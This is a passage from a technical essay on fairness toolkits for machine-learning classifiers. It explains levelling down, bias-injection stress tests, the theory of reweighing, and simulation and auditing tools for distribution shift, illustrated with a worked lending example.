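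| Reject option | Yes | Yes | Scores |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Yes | Yes | Calibrated scores |

The methods in the last three rows, the only ones open to a lender that cannot retrain its model, all treat applicants differently according to their group. Kamiran and Calders thought this a serious objection because an organisation can be legally accountable for such decisions, and because they saw a contradiction in using the sensitive attribute to make decisions independent of it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their own thresholds are a form of positive discrimination and would be inappropriate in many settings.

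The lender may also not know each applicant's group. OxonFair can estimate it with a second classifier, then use validation data in which the true groups are known to set thresholds that meet the fairness requirement for those groups. The original method assumes that everyone's true group is known, according to *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019).

### Levelling down

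Suppose the lender decides that equal opportunity is enough, and again has only yes-or-no decisions for the 1,000 audited applicants. It can raise group B's true positive rate to 0.80 by approving a random half of the group B applicants the model refused, or lower group A's rate to 0.60 by refusing a random quarter of the group A applicants the model approved.

| | Original model | Raise group B | Lower group A |
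|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, group A | 240 | 240 | 180 |
| Repayers approved, group B | 120 | 160 | 120 |
| Defaulters approved, group A | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Defaulters approved, group B | 20 | 110 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 73% | 73.5% |

An algorithm that maximises accuracy subject to equal opportunity will close the gap by approving fewer creditworthy people in group A. Sixty of them lose their loans, nobody in group B gains one, and the toolkit reports a gap of zero. Requiring exact demographic parity can be even worse. In the training file of 900 loans, if the model is allowed to use income but not group, the most accurate way to meet that requirement is to refuse everyone.

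Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They are concerned with losses to the better-off group that do not help the other. They trace the problem to metrics that measure only the difference between groups, which shrinks whether the worse-off group gains or the better-off group loses. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it currently serves best. They argue that levelling down harms people needlessly and is rarely justifiable in practice.

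The argument comes from political philosophy, where critics of strict equality object that making the better-off worse off is no improvement if nobody benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes fairness criteria based on other principles, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible (maximin) or ensuring that every group has enough (sufficientarianism).

Hardt and colleagues gave a reason to accept some loss of accuracy. If a lender can't profit from predicting group A well until it predicts group B equally well, it has an incentive to collect better data on group B. This is plausible if the lender can improve its model, but until it does, the creditworthy applicants it refuses also lose out.

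Earlier studies of image classifiers found that some methods levelled down, reducing performance for every group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, including reweighing and equalized odds post-processing, on 44 tasks with tabular data, the kind a lender has. Disadvantaged groups usually gained. Depending on the method, their rate of favourable decisions rose by a statistically large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the privileged groups' rate fell by a statistically large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly redistribute benefits. This is better than pure levelling down, but the privileged groups' losses may have been avoidable. In a test they describe as preliminary, Chen and colleagues applied the strongest method to the disadvantaged groups only. Those groups still gained, the privileged groups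 kept their benefits, and overall accuracy was about the same as when the method was applied to everyone.

The risk also exists outside experiments. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as housing, to reduce differences in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

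### How newer toolkits respond

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest requiring an acceptable minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates, so that no group has to be made worse off to narrow a gap. In 2024 they helped develop OxonFair, a toolkit that implements this idea. The user chooses a measure to maximise and a constraint, and the toolkit searches for the best threshold for each group. For example, `.fit(gm.accuracy, gm.recall.min, 0.8)` finds the most accurate thresholds at which at least 80% of creditworthy applicants in every group get a loan.

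A group well above the minimum can still fall towards it if that improves accuracy, so a minimum alone does not prevent levelling down. OxonFair's setting `force_levelling_up='+'` allows approval rates only to rise during the search. In the loan example, this would rule out lowering group A's rate. To raise group B's rate using yes-or-no decisions alone, the lender would approve 40 more people who repay and 90 more who default. Good scores would reduce the extra defaults, but the lender would still have to decide how many it could accept, and defaulting can harm the borrower too.

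If the lender can make only a fixed number of loans, the two approaches give the same result. Delaney and colleagues show that maximising the lowest true positive rate of any group under a cap on approvals leads to equal rates across groups, which is equal opportunity. The lender can then approve more people in group B only by approving fewer in group A. Minimum rates are therefore most useful where capacity can grow, as it might in medical screening.

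OxonFair can enforce equalized odds, but its developers advise against it. When they enforced it between men and women on Adult, the better-served group did worse on both types of error. The other group had slightly fewer false positives but a substantially lower true positive rate. OxonFair also slows down sharply as groups are added. On Adult, its search took 0.04 seconds with two groups and 43 seconds with five, while Fairlearn's reductions method took 20 and 47 seconds.

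Other toolkits have made smaller changes. Oracle revised its Guardian AI library in April 2024 to avoid solutions that make outcomes worse for a group, according to Oracle's *Release Notes*. Fairlearn's change notes for version 0.13.0 list an option for its threshold method to accept a small remaining gap between groups, except under equalized odds. A lender could use this option to limit how far either group's rate has to move, but it does not determine which group's rate moves.

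All these thresholds depend on the data used to set them. OxonFair's separate validation set protects against a model that has memorised its training records, but not against wrong labels that appear in both the training and validation data.

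## The case for injecting bias into training data

Wrong labels and missing records are hard to detect in a dataset but easy to introduce deliberately. A lender can copy its training data, damage the copy in a known way, train a model on it and measure how much worse the model gets. In *On Testing and Comparing Fair classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) propose adding this type of test, called bias injection, to AIF360 and Fairlearn.

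Fairness toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn offer many mitigation algorithms but little guidance on which to use when the data are biased. An ordinary test set is little help in choosing, because it usually has the same bias as the training data. A lender that injects bias into its training data knows the kind and amount of bias it added, and can score the model on records it left unaltered.

Sharma and colleagues propose a stability routine that would let users enter the range of bias they consider plausible for their own case, then report how much an algorithm's error rate and fairness metrics change across that range. They would also add comparison routines, taken from earlier work by Friedler and colleagues, to run several algorithms under the same conditions. Together these would form a practical checklist for any fairness algorithm before deployment. Sharma's PhD thesis, *On Recovering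 Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (2026), repeats the proposal almost unchanged.

### The bias model

The test uses a model of biased data from Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Group A's records are accurate, and three numbers describe the damage to group B's:

- **β_pos** is the probability that a record with a favourable true label stays in the file.
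- **β_neg** is the same probability for a record with an unfavourable true label.
- **ν** is the probability that a favourable label still in the file becomes an unfavourable one.

The model removes examples first, then changes some of the remaining labels, but only from favourable to unfavourable. With 200 repayers in group B, β_pos = 0.5 and ν = 0.2, about 100 repayers remain, and the file lists about 80 of them as repaid and 20 as defaulted. Blum and Stangl had cases like hiring in mind, where good candidates from a disadvantaged group might be less likely to apply, and a prejudiced manager might score their résumés too low. They used the model to prove that, under certain conditions, training on biased data with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier for the true population.

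The training file used earlier to illustrate reweighing fits this model. Suppose the lender's true file had 1,000 loans, with 300 repaid and 300 defaulted in group A and 200 of each in group B. Setting β_pos to 0.5 removes half of group B's repayers, which leaves group B with the 100 repaid and 200 defaulted loans shown in the earlier table.

| Group B | True file | After β_pos = 0.5 | After reweighing | After doubling repayers' weight |
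|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 200 | 100 | 133.3 | 200 |
| Defaulted | 200 | 200 | 166.7 | 200 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.50 |
| Share of all loans | 40% | 33% | 33% | 40% |

Reweighing misses the true base rate and also leaves group B with only a third of the data. Blum and Stangl consider another scheme that raises the share of favourable labels in group B to the level in group A. Here that means doubling the weight of group B's repayers, which restores the original file exactly. The scheme works because the two groups actually repaid equally often, as Blum and Stangl assume.

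A lender that knew β_pos could drop that assumption and weight each remaining repayer in group B by 1/β_pos. Sharma and colleagues prove that a suitably reweighted loss can recover the best fair classifier from a sample that under-represents a group, but they acknowledge that users seldom know β.

### The procedure

The test is short enough to write out in full:

```
split the data into train and test, and leave test alone

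repeat 5 times:
    for beta_pos in 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0:
        for beta_neg in 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0:
            biased = copy of train
            keep each favourable case in group B with probability beta_pos
            keep each unfavourable case in group B with probability beta_neg
            fit the algorithm on biased
            record its error rate and fairness gaps on test

    for nu in 0.0, 0.1, ..., 0.9:
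        biased = copy of train
        flip each favourable label in group B with probability nu
        fit the algorithm on biased
        record its error rate and fairness gaps on test
```

The test has 100 under-representation settings and 10 label-bias settings, which makes 550 training runs per algorithm with the repeats. It never combines the two kinds of bias, although Blum and Stangl's model allows it. The test needs no new data, so the main requirement is computing time.

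Suppose the lender's model may use both income and group. In group B of the true file, 120 people with high incomes repaid and 20 defaulted, while 80 people with low incomes repaid and 180 defaulted. The most accurate model approves a category if more people in it repaid than defaulted, so it approves people with high incomes and refuses those with low incomes. Injected bias changes its decisions only when it reverses the majority in one of these categories. The gaps below are group A's true positive rate minus group B's, on a test set with the same proportions as the true file.

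| Bias in group B's training records | Plain model approves, in group B | Gap | Reweighed model approves, in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High incomes | 0.20 | High incomes | 0.20 |
| β_pos = 0.5 | High incomes | 0.20 | High incomes | 0.20 |
| β_pos = 0.1 | Nobody | 0.80 | High incomes | 0.20 |
| β_neg = 0.1 | Everybody | −0.20 | High incomes | 0.20 |
| ν = 0.5 | Nobody | 0.80 | High incomes | 0.20 |
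| ν = 0.8 | Nobody | 0.80 | Nobody | 0.80 |

The plain model's rule changes from the original in 23 of the 100 under-representation settings. It refuses everyone in group B in 4 of them and approves everyone in 19. Two more settings are exact ties. The reweighed model keeps the original rule in all 100, because the weights pull group B's base rate towards that of the whole file, which stays between 0.39 and 0.61. Reweighing leaves the original gap of 0.20 in place, but it stops the injected bias from widening it.

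Label bias does more damage than missing records. If half of group B's repayers are missing, the group's high-income applicants still include 60 repayers and 20 defaulters, so the plain model approves them. If half of the repayers are instead mislabelled as defaulters, the high-income applicants appear to include 60 repayers and 80 defaulters, and the model refuses the entire group. Reweighing delays this refusal until ν reaches 0.8.

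The choice of metric also matters. With β_neg at 0.1, the plain model approves every defaulter in group B, but the true positive gap only changes sign. Sharma and colleagues' main measure in 2023 was the absolute size of that gap, which would stay at 0.20 and make the model look stable. The error rate and the false positive gap of 0.80 would both reveal the problem. Most of the main plots in the thesis use equalized odds, which includes false positives.

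### What happened to the toolkits' algorithms

Sharma and colleagues tested eight algorithms from AIF360: the seven described in the previous section and GerryFair, which is designed to be fair to many overlapping subgroups. They also tested adaptive reweighing, a method by Jiang and Nachum that adjusts its weights over repeated rounds of training and was not in AIF360. They left out some other AIF360 algorithms because they had limited computing resources and because the results depended too heavily on the settings. Excluding algorithms for the second reason probably makes the toolkit look more stable than it is.

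The four real datasets were Adult (45,000 people, compared by sex), Bank Marketing (41,000 customers, compared by age), COMPAS (6,000 defendants, compared by race) and German Credit (1,000 borrowers, compared by sex). The fifth dataset was synthetic, with 20,000 training examples. Most algorithms ran on top of two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM).

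On the plots, many fair algorithms began with slightly more errors and a smaller fairness gap than plain logistic regression, which is the trade they were designed to make. As the injected bias grew, some ended up with both more errors and a larger gap. For a closer comparison, the table uses results from Sharma's thesis to show the mean true positive gap across the 100 under-representation settings, with logistic regression as the underlying model. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across settings, so a small figure means the gap was stable.

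| Algorithm | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | German Credit | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 0.134 ± 0.111 | 0.120 ± 0.050 | 0.126 ± 0.024 | 0.103 ± 0.110 | 0.206 ± 0.107 |
| Reweighing | 0.109 ± 0.020 | 0.088 ± 0.011 | 0.123 ± 0.037 | 0.018 ± 0.009 | 0.122 ± 0.033 |
| Adaptive reweighing | 0.019 ± 0.011 | 0.039 ± 0.031 | 0.018 ± 0.009 | 0.023 ± 0.011 | 0.086 ± 0.079 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.016 ± 0.008 | 0.030 ± 0.011 | 0.029 ± 0.022 | 0.027 ± 0.014 | 0.029 ± 0.011 |
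| Grid search | 0.169 ± 0.131 | 0.255 ± 0.184 | 0.163 ± 0.096 | 0.102 ± 0.105 | 0.207 ± 0.149 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.172 ± 0.135 | 0.174 ± 0.175 | 0.246 ± 0.118 | 0.112 ± 0.114 | 0.022 ± 0.008 |
| GerryFair | 0.064 ± 0.087 | 0.224 ± 0.238 | 0.097 ± 0.082 | 0.024 ± 0.024 | 0.354 ± 0.245 |
| Group thresholds | 0.038 ± 0.020 | 0.069 ± 0.027 | 0.044 ± 0.021 | 0.074 ± 0.045 | 0.025 ± 0.017 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 0.088 ± 0.063 | 0.099 ± 0.054 | 0.171 ± 0.092 | 0.151 ± 0.124 | 0.219 ± 0.110 |
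| Reject option | 0.027 ± 0.018 | 0.118 ± 0.040 | 0.038 ± 0.019 | 0.098 ± 0.051 | 0.168 ± 0.043 |

Exponentiated gradient performed best. Its mean gap never exceeded 0.03, and its error rate was never more than one percentage point above the plain model's. Adaptive reweighing was nearly as good on the real datasets, but its error rate on COMPAS was 39%, compared with 32% for the plain model. Group thresholds kept the gap small on every dataset but increased errors more. On Bank Marketing, they almost doubled the error rate, from 11.6% to 22.7%.

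Sharma and colleagues also class ordinary reweighing as stable. On German Credit it cut the mean gap from 0.103 to 0.018, but on COMPAS the gap was 0.123 with reweighing and 0.126 without it, and it varied more with reweighing. A method can be stable because it resists the injected bias and still leave most of the original unfairness in place.

Grid search did badly, although it is the deterministic version of exponentiated gradient. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness might help when data are biased. This may be because, as in the earlier loan example, a small change in the data can move grid search from one model to another with a very different gap, while a mixture of models can adjust gradually.

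A small, steady gap can also come from a useless model. With an SVM instead of logistic regression, grid search had a mean gap of only 0.021 on German Credit, but its error rate was 29%. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a lender that approved everyone would have a gap of zero and an error rate of about 30%. A stability routine would have to report the error rate next to the gap, and preferably the approval rate too.

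One of the worst results might be unrelated to injected bias. Prejudice remover was wrong 65% of the time on COMPAS, worse than random guessing. Reversing all its decisions would cut the error rate to 35%, close to the other methods, so the code may have swapped the favourable and unfavourable labels. On the synthetic data, the same algorithm had the lowest error rate and the smallest gap.

### How well a plain model does

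Sharma and colleagues also report that a plain logistic regression trained on the right data is often more accurate and fairer than fair algorithms trained on biased data. This is a good argument for collecting better data, but because the training sets differed, the comparison doesn't show which algorithm a lender should use on the one dataset it has, with whatever bias that contains.

The comparison in the table above is fairer because the plain model there also learned from the biased data. The plain model had a smaller gap than the fair algorithm in 13 of the 45 pairings of nine algorithms with five datasets, and in ten of those 13 it also made fewer errors. These cases are a minority, and all involve grid search, prejudice remover, GerryFair or calibrated equalized odds. They still show that adding a fairness algorithm can leave a lender with both a larger gap and more errors.

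The loan file suggests why a plain model can withstand injected bias. A model that can use income but not group keeps its original rule in all 110 bias settings, because group A's undamaged records outweigh the damage to group B's. A logistic regression that includes group membership as a feature shares its other coefficients between the groups, so group A's records limit the effect of the damage in a similar way.

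The averages also don't show which bias does the harm. The grid weights all 100 settings equally, but group B looks less creditworthy than it really is in only 45 of them. It looks more creditworthy in another 45, and in the remaining 10 it loses both kinds of record at the same rate. A lender that suspects its file is missing repayers from group B should look mainly at the first 45. It is therefore better to let users enter their own range, as the proposal does, than to rank algorithms by their average over the full grid.

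### The theorems on reweighing

Sharma and colleagues offer two theorems to explain why reweighing is stable. Both cover missing records of one label in group B, which stay in the file with probability β. Neither covers label bias. Write L(h) for the loss of a model h, such as its errors, L′ for the same loss with reweighing, D for the true population and D_β for the biased one. E stands for the average over a population. The first theorem states that

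(α²/4) · E_D[L(h)] ≤ E_Dβ[L′(h)] ≤ (4/α) · E_D[L(h)]

where α measures how balanced the true population is. It is the smallest of the four shares formed by group and label, divided by the largest. In the lender's true file, α is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67.

The proof relies on random removal of records changing the sizes of the four subgroups but not the kinds of people in them. Reweighing then sets each subgroup's size to its group's share multiplied by its label's share. The proof shows that this product is always between α²/4 and 4/α times the subgroup's true size. Since β does not appear in either limit, the reweighed loss stays within a fixed multiple of the true loss however many records are missing.

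However, the multiple is large. The lender's income rule is wrong for 22% of the true file, and its reweighed error on the damaged file is 21.1%, but the theorem guarantees only that this error lies between 2.4% and 132%.

The second theorem concerns ĥ, the model with the lowest reweighed loss on N biased records. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_D[L(ĥ)] ≤ (16 / (α³β)) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)) + (16/α³) · E_D[L(h*)]

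where h* is the best possible classifier for the true population. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.1, and the lender wants this term to be at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. It then needs

N ≥ 128 · ln(40) / (0.5⁶ × 0.1² × 0.1²) ≈ 302 million records.

More data cannot reduce the second term, which is 128 times the best achievable error when α is 0.5. If the best classifier were wrong 1% of the time, this term alone would put the bound on the trained model's error rate at 128%. Even in a perfectly balanced population the factor is 16, so the bound is informative only if the best error is below 6.25%. On the four real datasets, the plain model's error rate ranged from about 12% to 32%.

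The theorems show that reweighing's guarantee does not collapse as records disappear, provided that enough data remain, but they are much too loose to explain the stability in the experiments. They also bound the loss rather than the fairness gap, although Sharma and colleagues point out that the guarantee would also cover a loss with a built-in fairness penalty. Sharma and colleagues leave a theory of exponentiated gradient and adaptive reweighing, the two methods with the best results, to future work.

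### Other tests of the ranking

Sharma and colleagues support their case by citing one study of a different kind of data error. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 classifiers on data with errors in people's recorded group membership. Four did consistently well, including two long-established fair classifiers, but the best choice varied with the dataset.

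Newer results support exponentiated gradient more clearly than reweighing. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated a loan application process with two groups. They raised group A's qualification scores by up to 60%, lowered group B's by the same percentage, and varied group A's share of applicants from 50% to 80%, which gave 16 scenarios. When the models learned from the data in a single batch, Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient with a demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16. AIF360's reweighing came second in nine.

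The fairness score combined the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, which favours a method with a demographic parity constraint. Inácio and colleagues also ranked the methods within each scenario, so their result compares the methods' fairness at a given level of bias. It does not measure how much a method changes as the bias grows, so reweighing could still be stable despite ranking second.

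Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, raise a more serious question about which settings to test. They injected bias into the training and validation data of seven datasets, two of them medical image collections, and kept the test sets clean. Under-representation did less harm than earlier research had suggested. Label bias did more, especially in combination with proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. They did not apply fairness algorithms to their models, so the study cannot confirm or overturn the ranking. They also removed members of the disadvantaged group regardless of label, which matches only the 10 settings in Sharma and colleagues' grid where β_pos equals β_neg.

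Even so, their result matches the loan example, where mislabelling half of group B's repayers did far more harm than losing them. The averages in Sharma's thesis come only from the 100 under-representation settings, and the label-bias results appear only as points on plots. Reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient looked stable on those plots as well. A toolkit that adopted the test would do better to report label bias separately and in more detail, since the ten label-bias settings would barely affect an average over all 110, even though label bias is the more harmful kind.

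Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their bias model is simple and cannot re-create real cases of data bias or address their causes. For example, it removes group B's repayers at random, whereas loan officers might have mostly turned away people with short credit histories. In that case, the repayers left in the data would differ from the missing ones, and giving the remaining repayers more weight would not make up for the loss. Sharma and colleagues suggest modelling how bias enters the data, which would allow tests of more kinds of bias and might lead to better remedies.

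## The case for simulation tools that cover many kinds of bias

Sharma and colleagues delete records and flip labels, but a lender might also record incomes less accurately for one group or mislabel one group's records more often. Several of these faults might occur together. An algorithm that handles missing records well won't necessarily handle these other problems. Some researchers therefore want a test environment in which users can choose among many kinds of bias and combine them.

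### A sandbox built on Fairlearn

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, built a prototype simulation environment in Python. They object that most fairness algorithms treat a gap between groups the same way whatever caused it. Suppose a hospital selects patients for a treatment using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. If a minority group has had less access to care, its patients will have lower costs than equally sick patients from other groups. Even if the hospital enforced equalized odds on the cost label, the minority patients it selected would still be sicker than the other patients it selected.

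A test in the sandbox has six stages:

1. The user loads a dataset, picks a standard one such as Adult, or generates synthetic data with chosen features and group sizes.
2. The user injects bias, which can remove people, corrupt features or change labels. It can affect a whole group or only those members with a particular label, and the user can inject several biases at once.
3. The user chooses a model, which can be any that follows scikit-learn's conventions.
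4. The sandbox applies one of four Fairlearn algorithms: exponentiated gradient, grid search, group thresholds, or CorrelationRemover, a pre-processing method that removes correlations between the sensitive attribute and the other features.
5. The sandbox calculates accuracy and fairness metrics.
6. It plots the results at each level of bias, on both the corrupted data and the original data.

Like Sharma and colleagues' test, the sandbox corrupts only the training data, so it can score the repaired model against the original labels.

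Corrupted labels can reverse a finding. Suppose the lender's file wrongly lists half of group B's 200 repayers as defaulters, and its model approves everyone with a high income. In group B, the model approves 60 people listed as repayers and 80 listed as defaulters. The file lists 300 defaulters in group B, so the false positive rate appears to be 0.27, compared with 0.20 in group A. The lender would conclude that its model was too lenient with group B's defaulters. But only 20 of the 80 really defaulted, out of 200 true defaulters in the group, so the true rate is 0.10.

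Akpinar and colleagues give a similar example with CorrelationRemover. They deleted more and more of one group's training examples and measured the accuracy of the repaired model. Accuracy appeared to rise with the bias when they measured it on the biased data, but it did not improve significantly on the original data.

### The recovery theorem

Akpinar and colleagues used the sandbox to test Blum and Stangl's theorem that a fairness constraint can undo the effect of missing records. In the theorem, a rule h\* assigns everyone a label, and each label then flips at random with probability η, which is less than 0.5. No model can predict this noise, so h\* is the best possible classifier. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and β is again the share of group B's favourable cases that stay in the data.

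The theorem states that, among all classifiers that satisfy equalized odds on the damaged data, none makes fewer errors on those data than h\*, provided that two conditions hold:

- h\* approves the same share of each group.
- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

The first condition ensures that h\* satisfies equalized odds. Random deletion removes the same proportion of favourable cases whether h\* approves or refuses them, so group B's true positive rate doesn't change. It removes no unfavourable cases, so the false positive rate doesn't change either. If the two groups' rates matched before the deletion, they still match afterwards.

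The second condition rules out a model that refuses everyone. Such a model also satisfies equalized odds, and it could make fewer errors than h\* if the damaged data had too few favourable labels. Among the people h\* approves in group A, favourable labels outnumber unfavourable ones by 1 − 2η per person. In group B the difference is (1 − η)β − η, which can be negative. The condition requires the sum of these differences, weighted by group size, to be positive. With groups of equal size and η = 0.4, more than a third of group B's favourable cases must remain. Akpinar and colleagues print the condition without the final −η, so their version excludes nothing.

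### How much data recovery needs

The theorem assumes unlimited data. To find out how much data is enough in practice, Akpinar and colleagues simulated people with three features, made group B 20% of the population, and set η to 0.4. These values satisfy the second condition at every level of β. They trained a logistic regression with seven parameters, with and without an equalized odds constraint, and repeated each experiment 50 times. For the constrained model they used Fairlearn's grid search.

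Their main measure was fidelity, the share of test cases on which two classifiers make the same prediction:

fidelity = (cases with the same prediction) / (all test cases)

The paper's formula gives the share of cases on which the classifiers disagree, but the reported results give the share on which they agree. The table shows the constrained model's fidelity to the best classifier, averaged over all levels of deletion.

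| Training examples | Mean fidelity | Comparison with the unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.837 | Often worse when the bias was small or moderate |
| 3,000 | 0.942 | Worse when 20% or fewer of group B's favourable cases were missing |
| 30,000 | 0.982 | Better at almost every level of bias |

With 300 examples, group B has about 60 people, about 30 of them with favourable labels. Deleting 90% of those 30 leaves about three. The constrained model then agreed with the best classifier on only 64% of group B's test cases. Its equalized odds gap was still smaller than the unconstrained model's, as it was at all three sample sizes, so a lender that looked only at the gap would have thought the repair had worked.

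Akpinar and colleagues conclude that many practical applications have too little data, or too little bias, for the constraint to help. But their exact numbers depend on an unusually hard task. With label noise η at 0.4, even the best classifier is right only 60% of the time. The amount of data needed to learn from noisy labels grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2η)², so halving the noise to 0.2 would cut the data needed about ninefold. A real model with dozens of features, however, would need more data than one with three.

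The choice of grid search could also have affected the results, since it was among the least stable methods in Sharma and colleagues' tests. But Akpinar and colleagues repeated the experiment with group thresholds and got very similar results, so grid search is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The threshold method failed to run in a few of the smallest and most heavily biased samples, because it needs the model to make both kinds of prediction in each group.

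### Unequal base rates and other biases

The theorem no longer applies when h\* approves different shares of the two groups. If it approves a share p of a group, its true positive rate there is

TPR = (1 − η)p / [(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)]

With η = 0.4, this is 0.60 for a group in which h\* approves half the people and 0.86 for one in which it approves 80%. The best classifier therefore violates equalized odds, and a strict constraint excludes it. When Akpinar and colleagues tested these two rates with 30,000 training examples and 40% of group B's favourable cases missing, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 42% of group B's test cases, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

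Label noise can cause the same problem. Akpinar and colleagues kept group A's noise at 40% and varied group B's from 0 to 45%. Fidelity in group B fell as the two noise levels moved apart. The constraint can therefore do harm even when group B's labels are more accurate than group A's. If 10% of group B's labels are wrong and h\* approves half of each group, the true positive rate of h\* is 0.90 in group B and 0.60 in group A, so equalized odds again excludes h\*.

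Other biases did less damage until they became extreme. When Akpinar and colleagues deleted members of group B regardless of label, the model still agreed with the best classifier on more than 90% of the group's test cases at lower levels of deletion. Agreement fell to 69% when 99% of the group was missing, but learning from the roughly 60 people left would have been hard for any algorithm. When they replaced one of the three features with zero for some members of group B, fidelity stayed above 0.95 at most levels, but it fell to 0.635 when they did this to the whole group.

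Group thresholds did worse than grid search in the missing-feature case. The best classifier in this case slightly violates equalized odds. Grid search can leave a small gap to improve accuracy, but the threshold method has to remove the gap completely, which moves its decisions further from those of the best classifier.

These results are a good argument for testing more than one bias. A lender that tried only missing records, with equal base rates and plenty of data, would conclude that equalized odds repairs the damage. If it then changed only the base rates, it would conclude that equalized odds does not. The algebra explains the failures under unequal base rates and label noise, so they aren't just accidents of the simulation. Akpinar and colleagues present the sandbox as a way to form hypotheses. Because it needs unbiased data for reference, they recommend using it only with synthetic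 data unless the user understands the biases in a real dataset very well.

*FairSelect* (2026) extends the idea to medicine. It uses a set of synthetic clinical datasets, each with the kind of bias that a particular fairness technique should correct, and a baseline dataset with no dominant bias. This is a sensible minimum test, since a technique that fails on the problem it was designed for is unlikely to be useful elsewhere. But a hospital often won't know which bias its data has, so it also needs to know what each technique does to other kinds of bias.

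### Shifting the population

The sandbox corrupts training data but leaves the test population unchanged. A lender that expands into a new region may have accurate records, but its new applicants differ from its old ones. *Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, a 2022 workshop paper by Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, proposes an "auditor" for this kind of change. The auditor varies one group's share of the population and the share of people with a given outcome, each from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, which gives 81 scenarios.

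To work out how many people of each kind a scenario needs, the auditor uses iterative proportional fitting. It starts with the four counts in the original data, scales them to match the new group totals, then scales them again to match the new outcome totals, and repeats until both fit. For the file of 900 loans used earlier to illustrate reweighing, a scenario with 1,000 loans, half from group B and half repaid, would look like this:

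| | Original file | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 300 | 293 |
| Group A, defaulted | 300 | 207 |
| Group B, repaid | 100 | 207 |
| Group B, defaulted | 200 | 293 |

The auditor then draws the required number of records at random, with replacement, from each of the four original categories. This changes the mix of categories but keeps the features of repayers and defaulters in each group the same.

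The scaling also preserves the relation between group and outcome. Group A's odds of repaying are twice group B's in the original file (300 to 300, against 100 to 200) and in all 81 scenarios. Likewise, if two groups repay equally often in the original data, they do so in every scenario. This is a serious gap in the grid, because a lender using it would never test what happens when a large employer closes and only group B's base rate falls.

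Bhanot and colleagues used the auditor to test reweighing. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and counted a model as fair if its equalized odds gap was at most 0.1. On MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive care patients, the models predicted death within 30 days, and the study compared Black and White patients. Reweighing met the target in most scenarios but missed it in some, such as when most patients were White and 30% died. On Adult, where the study compared men and women, reweighing missed the target in almost all scenarios. With equal numbers of men and women, it reduced the gap when 10% to 70% of people had low incomes but increased it when the share was higher. It also lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, in every case they compared on Adult.

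This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that reweighing is stable, since a gap can be steady and still too large. Bhanot and colleagues also used a stricter metric and changed the population.

The workshop version changes the mix before dividing the data into training and test sets, so both have the same new mix. This shows whether reweighing would work for a hospital that has different patients and trains its own model, but not what would happen if that hospital used a model trained elsewhere. Drawing records with replacement before the split can also put copies of the same patient's record in both sets, which would make the models look better than they are.

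The full version, the Fairness Auditor, followed in 2023. It covers several mitigation algorithms and simultaneous shifts in the training and test data. It adds a Deviation Metric, which measures how much an algorithm's fairness and accuracy change under the shifts, and an interactive Fairness Report for comparing results across datasets, algorithms and metrics. *Synthetic data generation and evaluation for fairness* (Bhanot, 2023) reports that the performance of models and mitigation algorithms varied between datasets and that some shifts increased bias.

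### Searching for the worst case

A fixed grid can miss the most harmful shifts. *Adversarial Auditing of Machine Learning Models under Compound Shift* (Bhanot, Wei and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid with a search. Its Adversarial Auditor trains one model on the original data and changes only the test data, so it does show what happens to a finished model in a new population. It freely varies the shares of all four combinations of group and outcome, which would include the closure of group B's employer. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that chooses each new mix based on earlier results, to search for mixes that combine low accuracy with high unfairness. It can also search for the conditions in which the model works best.

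Bhanot and colleagues compared three search methods with the grid and with random mixes, giving each 81 tests. On MIMIC-III, two of the three methods found worse cases than the grid or the random mixes did. In one such case, the model had a balanced accuracy of 0.54, barely better than guessing, and an equalized odds gap of 0.39. On Adult, where they looked for the best conditions, all three methods and the random mixes beat the grid, so part of the improvement comes from not using the grid.

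A search for extremes tends to select results that look bad partly by chance, especially with samples as small as the 1,500 records per test used for MIMIC-III. A lender should therefore repeat the worst case with a fresh sample. The search also ignores how likely a shift is, so it may find a population that the lender will never meet.

### Tests supplied by the people affected

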